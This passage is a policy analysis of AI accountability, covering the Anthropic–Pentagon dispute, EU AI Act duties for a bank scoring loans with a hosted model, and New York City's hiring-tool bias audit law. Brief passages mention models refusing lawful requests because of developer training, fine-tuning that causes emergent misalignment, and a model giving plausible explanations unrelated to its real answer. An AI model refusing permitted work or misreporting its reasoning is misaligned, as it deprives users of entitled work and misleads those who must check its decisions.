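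OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". He was writing in anger about a competitor, so his opinion is poor evidence of what the layer does. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

| | Anthropic | Suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms |
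|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful uses except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful uses |
| Limits outside the contract | Training, and a monitor that can't intervene | Each developer's training, and in OpenAI's case a reported safety layer |
| Position with the Pentagon | Barred from defence work | Eligible to take over that work |

Every leading American developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and a military version presumably keeps some of that training. A supplier can therefore accept the clause, which promises the Pentagon every lawful use, and still deliver a model that refuses one of those uses. Anthropic put its exclusions in writing, so a procurement officer could at least read them before signing. With a supplier that accepted the clause, the officer may discover the limits only when the model refuses a request.

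## The EU AI Act applied to a bank that builds on a hosted model

Most companies that build on a hosted model accept the supplier's standard terms, whereas the Pentagon could negotiate with its supplier and take its work elsewhere when that failed. In the European Union, the AI Act will also assign duties to each party in advance. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so this section uses a bank's credit scoring as its example.

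Suppose a bank in Frankfurt builds a scoring system for consumer loans on a large general-purpose model from an American company, which it accesses through an API. The bank has fine-tuned the model on its old loan files and written the model's instructions. The model reads an applicant's form, bank statements and tax letters, and returns a score from 0 to 100. A clerk sees each score and nearly always follows it. Ana, a freelance translator, applies for a €20,000 loan. Her clients pay her irregularly, and the model treats the months without income as unemployment. The bank refuses her, although she could comfortably have repaid the loan.

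### One bank in two roles

Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The bank does both, and Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that one organisation can hold both roles. The American company is the provider of a general-purpose model, a separate legal category with its own duties. Those duties apply to a company based outside the Union if it supplies the model in the Union.

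The bank could also have become a provider by accident. *Article 25*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text as amended in July 2026, makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The bank could meet the third condition if a loan officer started using its general office assistant to score applicants.

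In all three cases the original supplier must help the new provider. The amended article lists technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the supplier does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of use would presumably be enough.

The Frankfurt bank built its own system on a model, so it relies on Article 25(4) instead. This paragraph requires a written agreement between the bank and its supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. It doesn't mention failure modes or testing. On a plain reading, a bank that repurposes an office assistant has a more specific claim to help than one that sets out to build a credit system, provided the assistant's supplier hasn't opted out.

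The main duties in Ana's case are as follows.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Model developer | Keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| 55 | Model developer, if the model poses systemic risk | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
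| 25(4) | Developer and bank | Agree in writing on information, access and help |
| 9 to 15 | Bank, as provider of the system | Manage risks, check data, write documentation, keep logs, design for human oversight, reach suitable accuracy |
| 26 | Bank, as deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, inform applicants |
| 27 | Bank, as deployer | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |

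The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the bank's model probably exceeds that threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it for dangers on a European scale, such as helping with serious cyberattacks. The tests don't have to cover how the model reads a freelancer's bank statement.

*Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) is more relevant to Ana. It requires the people overseeing a system to have the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who has two minutes per file and whose manager dislikes exceptions arguably lacks that authority. The bank must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell Ana that it used a high-risk system. The general duty to monitor the system is lighter for banks, which can meet it by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

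Article 27 requires an impact assessment mostly from public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but it also covers two categories of private use, one of which is credit scoring, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. The bank has to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. A careful assessment would list applicants with irregular incomes among those affected.

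Under the Act, the provider writes instructions and the deployer follows them, which gives each some reason to check the other. Here the bank is both provider and deployer, so it writes the instructions for itself. It also carries out its own conformity assessment, since the Act doesn't require an outside body to approve credit-scoring systems. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent bias audit of some hiring software.

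### Duties that depend on the developer's knowledge

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines what a company would need from its suppliers to meet each of the high-risk duties. The table adapts the paper's results to the bank.

| Bank's duty | What the developer knows | What the bank can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks it found, safeguards it added, scope of its tests | Study the risks of scoring loan applicants |
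| Data governance (Article 10) | What the training data contained, checks for bias | Check its own loan files |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Logs inside the hosted service | Store every input and score |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Where performance drops, known vulnerabilities | Test the finished system on old applications |
| Monitoring after launch (Article 72) | Updates and newly discovered faults | Watch for shifts in scores |
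| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Incidents at other customers | Investigate its own |

The logs could matter a great deal in Ana's case. Schnurr notes that a company calling a model through an API typically can't see the supplier's logs, and the Act requires the company to keep only the logs under its control. The bank could therefore produce Ana's documents, its own instructions and the score, but it would have no record of whether the developer had added hidden instructions or changed a filter that week. The Fable 5 case showed that both are possible. A second run of Ana's file might give a different score. The bank could run it fifty times to measure the model's ordinary randomness, but it still wouldn't know what the service was doing on the day of the refusal.

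Under the Act, regulators also get more information than the bank does. Annex XI lists what the developer must document for regulators, including the computing power used in training, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and its methods for detecting bias. The shorter Annex XII, for companies building on the model, includes the number of parameters and the type and origin of the data, but not the computing power or the bias methods. Article 53 separately requires the developer to give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The bank could argue that this covers known biases, but the developer could dispute that.

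A bank that uses the model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr recommends that the bank ask the cloud company for information and that the cloud company ask the developer. He concedes that Article 25(4) largely does not address the second request. He would also limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the bank about the high-risk system, and let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms.

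Those limits suit large suppliers. Schnurr's paper belongs to a research series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though he alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions. His reason for the limits is still serious. If every supplier whose service might end up in a credit system had to prepare for that use, some would refuse to serve banks, and it makes little sense to require a written agreement for a search engine that an AI agent calls for a few seconds. He adds that a supplier that markets its model to lenders, or knows and accepts that they use it, shouldn't be able to avoid these obligations with a disclaimer.

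### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

The bank is already responsible for its scoring system. If it fine-tunes the hosted model, it may also become the provider of a model, with the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53. The Act doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

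The guidelines give an approximation for the number of operations *C* needed to train a standard large language model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*.

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If the bank's model has 70 billion parameters and its loan files come to 100 million tokens,

*C* ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.2 × 10^19 operations.

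For an original model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, some 80,000 times higher. The bank would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens to cross it. At 2,000 tokens per file, that is four billion loan files, or roughly nine for every EU resident.

The bank probably doesn't know how much computing power the developer used, because Annex XII doesn't oblige the developer to tell it. If the bank can't estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The bank's fine-tuning uses about 1/800 of the lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

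A bank that fine-tunes a hosted model through an API may not count as the one modifying it. The weights usually stay with the developer, and the European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification.

The Commission wanted a number that small companies could check, and it argues that a modification on this scale should change a model significantly. The number is a reasonable measure of added capability but a poor measure of changed behaviour, since the experiments on emergent misalignment needed only 6,000 examples to make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This has limited consequences for a bank, because the high-risk rules make it responsible for the finished system however little training it did. A company that fine-tunes a model for a use outside the high-risk list could damage the model just as badly and have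 far fewer duties.

The bank can also become a model provider through how it obtains the model. Suppose the American company supplies a model only outside Europe and clearly excludes its use in the Union. If the bank obtains it through its New York branch and builds it into the Frankfurt system, the guidelines also treat the bank as the provider of a model it didn't train, with documentation duties for it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

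### Dates and enforcement so far

Ana's position depends on when the bank refuses her. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The table shows the new dates from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) and the dates for general-purpose models.

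| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

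The Commission can now demand information from model developers, evaluate their models, require a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early October 2026, it appeared to have announced no fines under these powers. That isn't surprising after two months, especially as it has promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" approach.

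Until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require the bank to log Ana's application, give the clerk authority to overrule the score, or assess the effect on Ana's rights. The bank must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the amended Act doesn't require it to guarantee that the clerk reaches any particular level. The order of the dates makes some sense, because developers have to produce their documentation before banks have to rely on it.

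A bank that launches early may avoid the high-risk rules for longer. Under the amended Act, a system lawfully in service before the deadline can continue without the new duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A bank with a conventional scoring formula could leave it unchanged for years. A bank that uses a hosted model doesn't control all of the design and must move to a new version when the developer retires the old one. The amendments don't specify whether replacing the model is a significant change, but it would be hard to argue otherwise when the model produces the score.

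The bank and the developer also have different regulators. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developer, while the national financial supervisor will usually oversee the bank's system. If the supervisor can't get the model information it needs for an investigation, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it, but Ana has no such power.

### What Ana can demand

EU data-protection law already gives Ana more protection than the AI Act does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. When it allows such a decision, for instance because a contract requires it, the person can usually contest the result and have a human intervene. The bank would argue that these rules don't apply because a clerk made the decision.

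The Court of Justice largely ruled out that reply in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule therefore probably still applies to a bank whose clerk nearly always follows the score.

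The Court was concerned that the lender would otherwise have to explain a score that it hadn't calculated and generally couldn't explain, while the agency that could explain it would owe the applicant nothing. The complaint about the AI Act is very similar. The Court placed the duty on the agency because it knew how the score was calculated. But SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business. An American company that runs a model on the bank's instructions usually counts as a processor acting for the bank, so the duty to explain stays with the bank.

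In February 2025, the Court described what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

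The bank can produce an explanation of this kind without the developer's help. It could rerun Ana's application with the same annual income spread evenly over twelve months. If her score rises from 41 to 68, the timing of her payments had lowered it. This works only while the bank can still run the same version of the model, so its right to use that version should last at least as long as the period for complaints. The model's own written explanation is a weaker substitute, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

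From 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive also lets Ana demand an explanation from the lender, put her own case and have the lender review the decision. These rights apply if automated processing played any part in the assessment, even if a clerk was also involved. Article 86 of the AI Act will also entitle her to an explanation of the system's role, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. That right depends on the postponed classification rules, so she probably can't use it before December 2027.

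Ana may get her loan by using these rights, but compensation is much harder to get. Suppose that after the refusal she borrows from another lender at 9% instead of 6% and repays over five years. She pays about €415 a month instead of €387, or about €1,700 more in total.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help Ana, but the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Its recitals exclude pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination when they stand alone. The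 €1,700 is pure economic loss, so she can't recover it under the directive.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have fitted her case better. It would have let courts order the bank or another provider to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach of duty had led to the system's output. National law would still have decided which losses could be compensated. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

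Ana can still claim under the GDPR if the bank caused her loss by breaching it, for example by ignoring her request for human review. A mistaken score isn't automatically a breach. If the system disadvantages women or an ethnic group, she may have a claim under discrimination law. Otherwise she depends on national law, and German negligence law generally doesn't compensate for purely financial loss. A German court might treat the AI Act's duties as rules meant to protect applicants, which would give her another basis for a claim, but nobody can count on that yet. Given these limits, few people would go to court over €1,700.

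### Does the burden fall on the party that knows least?

Critics of the Act's division of duties say it puts the heaviest ones on the party that knows the least. They are right if the bank needs facts it can't discover, the developer can withhold those facts, and moving duties to the developer would reduce wrong refusals.

The bank doesn't know what the model learned in training or what the developer changed recently, but the developer doesn't know the bank's customers, its threshold for approving a loan or how closely its clerks read the files. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 4% of all sound applicants but 20% of sound freelance applicants, who make up 2% of the total. The rate for everyone else is then about 3.7%, so the freelancers barely affect the average. Someone has to measure the error rate for freelancers separately, and the bank is in a much better position to do so than a developer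 that has never seen its loan files.

Some of the relevant information is unknown to both the bank and the developer. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records don't show mistakes like Ana's. No document from the developer could fill that gap, but the bank could find out by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and tracking whether they repay.

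Article 53 gives the bank a right to information from the developer, and the bank can complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks its duties. Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, also promise to keep standard documentation and to answer further requests from companies building on their models, normally within 14 days. Signing is voluntary, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal. A developer that refuses to sign still has the same duties but can show compliance by other means. Even when a developer has signed, the documentation describes the model in general and doesn't show the bank what happened to a particular request.

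A contract can cover that by requiring notice before any change to the model or its filters, a record of which version and safeguards handled each request, and help with serious complaints. Schnurr distinguishes what a supplier should send unprompted, such as news of an update, from what it should provide on request, such as the history of a suspected failure. For secrets that the developer won't show a customer, he suggests a trusted third party that examines them and reports to the bank. EU financial rules help a bank negotiate such terms because they already require audit rights in contracts for critical technology, as well as a plan for leaving the supplier. A large bank can probably get much of this, but a small lender that signs up online probably can't, so the template contract terms that the AI Office may draft would help small lenders most.

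The critics' last claim is the weakest. If the developer had to guarantee that its model was fit for credit scoring, it would need to study lending in 27 countries, then do similar work for hiring, school admissions and every other high-risk use. Many developers would ban those uses instead. The Act seems right to make the bank answer for a system it chose to build. The Act's real weakness is that it gives the bank no clear right to records of individual requests or to notice of changes. Granting those rights would cost developers far less than making them liable for every loan.

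### Governing each decision at the bank

Another reply, from Wang (2026) in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, is that the organisation that bears the consequences should have the final say over each important action. Wang accepts that developers should decide whether a dangerous capability is safe to release, because they see the danger first. But a developer can't know whether a particular transfer, software change or refusal is acceptable under a customer's rules. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

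His preferred method keeps a file of evidence for each action and has five checkpoints. In Ana's case, the bank would first check whether its rules allow the system to propose a refusal in decisions of this type. It would then open a record of the proposed refusal and write down the assumptions, including "no employment in March and April". A named person would approve or reject the refusal, and the bank would close the record by noting what it actually did. The format is the same whichever company supplies the model, so the bank can change suppliers without losing its records.

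The third checkpoint might have helped Ana. A clerk who reads that a translator was unemployed for two months can check this against her invoices, whereas a score of 41 alone gives the clerk little to question. The reviews also seem affordable. If the bank refuses 300 people a day and each review takes 15 minutes, they would take 75 hours a day, or about ten full-time staff.

Wang raises several objections to his own scheme. Developers may know about failures that their customers can't see. He answers that developers should disclose more, so his scheme depends on the documentation duties and can't replace them. Some organisations will also review badly, so he accepts minimum standards set by the developer. He grants that a company working entirely within one supplier's products may not need a separate record.

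Wang compares the two approaches on six criteria and rates control by the deployer higher on five. This result is less impressive than it looks because the criteria include portability between suppliers and the quality of the evidence left behind, which his method was designed to provide. He works for a company, Ond Holdings, and acknowledges that the paper is closer to this method than to its alternatives. He reports no trial in which the method reduced errors.

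A complete record shows that a clerk approved the refusal, but not that she thought about it, and people who review hundreds of machine scores tend to start agreeing with them. Although the bank has final authority and can overrule a score, it can't make a model answer when the developer's training or filters block the request, as the Pentagon feared might happen in combat. This is tolerable for a loan because the clerk can do the assessment by hand.

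A bank could reduce its dependence on the developer by using the hosted model only to extract figures such as income, rent and existing debts from the documents, and calculating the score with its own conventional formula. The whole system would still be high-risk, and the bank would still need to know when the model changed. But a clerk could compare each figure with the bank statement, and the bank could explain the formula to Ana line by line. If the formula had averaged her income over a year, the bank would probably have lent her the money.

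## New York City's bias audit law: what an audit duty produced

The EU will let the Frankfurt bank assess its own credit system, but New York City has a stricter rule for hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law was the first to require bias audits of commercial software, so New York has the longest record of the results of such a requirement.

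### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to screen people for a job or promotion, but only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the software meets the city's definition of that phrase only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

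An employer with a covered tool must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also notify candidates 10 business days before using the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer must provide one only if another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

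### What the impact ratio measures

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 40 men and 28 women. The impact ratio for women is 28% divided by 40%, or 0.70. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

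American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

The 0.70 ratio doesn't establish much by itself. With 100 men and 100 women, a tool equally likely to select either would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time by chance. With 1,000 of each, chance would no longer be a believable explanation, but the cause would still be unclear. The tool might penalise career breaks, or the men who applied might have had more relevant experience.

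The ratio also doesn't measure validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A lottery would score close to 1.0 for every group in a large enough sample. A rejected woman can't tell from the 0.70 whether the tool was wrong about her, since it also rejected 60 of the men.

Auditors don't have to test for bias by age or disability. They may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, these exclusions removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups. Employers that use the same vendor can pool their data, so a company's audit may mainly describe other companies' applicants.

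### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as job applicants would, in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether anything had been missed.

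Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. More audits appeared later, and at least 116 were public by early November 2024.

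Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, so the compliance rate could be higher than 18 out of 391, or about 5%. It would be 46% if 39 companies used such a tool, and just under 6% if 313 did.

The number is unknown because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. Suppose a company gives a software score 34% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and work experience 33% each. The law covers the software. If the company moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, the law no longer covers it, though the company would hire almost the same people. Applicants can't see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion about whether it applies.

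An employer that has posted nothing may therefore have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may also be waiting for an auditor or have an audit that it prefers not to publish. An outsider can count the employers that complied but can't tell which of the others broke the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

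The published results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The low count may reflect fair tools or withheld audits. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant sue. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

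### One violation or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a detailed account. They work for a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits, so they have some interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper reports the same main figures.

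DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has ruled on these, and some may be lawful, but a few borderline judgements can't explain a gap this wide. According to DLA Piper, DCWP's staff hadn't used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

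The true gap could be larger. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review couldn't identify employers that had published none.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's helpline, about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, six months before the audit came out, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her agency hadn't received a significant number of complaints. She also said that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to enforce the law. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because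 candidates often don't know that a tool has scored them and the helpline misdirected most of the test calls.

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better tracking of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. *Null Compliance* had stated that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement.

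The agency has changed since then. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its head in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. In October DCWP proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. A council bill described by Hoodline (2026) would add an AI oversight office inside DCWP with its own complaints portal.

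Rejected applicants can't sue under Local Law 144 itself. The mayor's proposed POWER Act would let individuals and workers sue over unfair or "other unlawful practices", according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The final wording and the courts would determine whether this covers a missing bias audit.

These changes address the agency's lack of expertise and its handling of complaints, but employers still decide whether the law covers their tools. The measures announced so far don't include a fine under Local Law 144. Levine's largest success, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The settlement also requires DoorDash to set up a system for workers to send trip information directly to the agency. DCWP has no comparable source of hiring data.

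### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 positions. He sued Workday rather than the employers, under federal laws against discrimination by age, race and disability. Those laws apply to employers and their agents. Mobley argues that Workday becomes a company's agent when the company delegates screening out applicants to it, so Workday is liable for any resulting discrimination.

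The case is before Judge Rita Lin, who also ruled on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The court let the agency argument proceed, partly to avoid a liability loophole, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Without that argument, an employer could blame software it didn't design, and the vendor could reply that it wasn't the one hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, supported Mobley on this point.

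In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide group claim for age discrimination. Workday then argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026) but dismissed a disability claim and some claims under California law. The plaintiffs revised and refiled those claims. In June the court ruled on another motion to dismiss, but the law firm Duane Morris says this was not a final ruling on the merits. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

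Workday denies this and says it doesn't train its recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, a tool can disadvantage a group through other information. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools use gaps in employment, which are common among people who have been seriously ill.

A lawsuit can force a vendor to produce internal records and pay damages. Mobley's lawsuit concerns age, which New York's audits don't measure, but he sued in 2023 and still has no verdict. Few applicants could bring a similar case, because a single rejection gives a person little reason to suspect the software.

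Federal support has also weakened. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop enforcing civil rights law on the basis of disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still sue on that basis, and the statistics in a published audit would help them, which gives an employer with poor results another reason to keep its audit private.

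### Documents and control

Critics of compliance regimes say that they produce documents instead of control. This is true of an audit law only if a company can comply by publishing a report without fixing the problems it reveals, and no one with power checks the report against the tool. Local Law 144 fitted this description well until the end of 2025. An employer complies if it posts an impact ratio of 0.30 but breaks the law if it posts nothing, even if its tool shows no disparity between groups.

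The law's defenders can argue that it was meant to work through publicity, which would lead applicants to avoid biased tools, regulators to notice them, and vendors to improve them to keep customers. But ordinary applicants are unlikely to choose between employers this way, because the audits are so hard to find. Even the trained students often failed to find one after clicking through an average of 19 pages. There is a little evidence that the law had an effect, since one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs in order to comply. Vendors may also have fixed problems before their first audit, which published ratios wouldn't reveal.

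Much of the failure comes from how New York wrote the law. Legislators could require every employer to declare which hiring software it uses, whether or not it thinks the law applies, and to file its audits in a public register. An employer that declared a tool but filed no audit would have to explain why. Legislators could also require an investigation when an impact ratio falls below 0.8. Putting the audit duty on vendors would be harder for a city, because many vendors are based outside it.

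Better drafting wouldn't remove the auditor's conflict of interest. The auditor isn't allowed any other financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose clients by reporting bad results. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found false data from third-party auditors as well as from the companies they inspected. A regulator can reduce this pressure by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. When researchers tried this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and rechecked some of the readings, auditors reported more honestly and the factories cut their pollution.

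Access is harder to fix because most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool. An audit also covers a past period, so a vendor that changes its model a week after the audit may be selling an untested tool for most of the following year.

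### Certificates, registers and continuous monitoring

To certify a company against the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor checks whether it has policies, risk assessments and people responsible for its AI systems, and whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks, and covers the management system rather than any model. A company could hold one while using the tool with the 0.70 ratio, as long as it followed a sound process for finding and dealing with such problems.

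The company also chooses which parts of its business to have certified. Employers in New York have similar discretion, but this certificate states its scope, so customers can see what it leaves out. The certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for noticing bias, but poor evidence that a particular tool is fair.

California lawmakers have considered a public registry of AI auditors. A registry could help customers find an auditor and make it easier to exclude dishonest ones. It wouldn't by itself give auditors access to a vendor's model or stop the companies they inspect from paying them.

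Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028, so it has no results to judge yet. Under a separate hiring rule in force since January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Publishing the impact ratio doesn't cure the violation. Somebody still has to measure the effect, so such a ban would work better alongside a reliable audit.

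Continuous monitoring is meant to solve the problem of audits going out of date. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system that passed an assessment once will still comply later. Dussert's program, GOVLLM, has several small language models score a system's answers against legal criteria such as transparency and data protection. It combines the scores into a weighted average,

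*S* = Σ *w* × *s*,

where *s* is the score on one criterion and *w* is its weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, scores of 1, 1 and 0 give a respectable 0.8 despite a complete failure on the last criterion. The program therefore also sets a minimum for each criterion and stops using a model that falls below any of them. When the judges disagree too much, it refers the case to a person.

The judges aren't yet reliable enough for this. In a test on 49 cases, their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert used small models that can run on one laptop so that no data leaves the organisation, and larger ones might do better. The idea that disagreement between judges indicates real legal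 uncertainty is also untested.

An employer can monitor a hiring tool more simply, by recalculating its impact ratios from its own records every month. It would have to allow for chance variation. If 100 men and 100 women apply each month and the tool selects from both groups with the same 34% probability, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will still fall below 0.8 in about one month in four. Combining several months of data would reduce these false alarms but delay the discovery of a real problem. The employer also has to give the results to someone with the authority to stop using the tool, because more frequent reports won't correct a problem on their own.

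## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal: who answered for it

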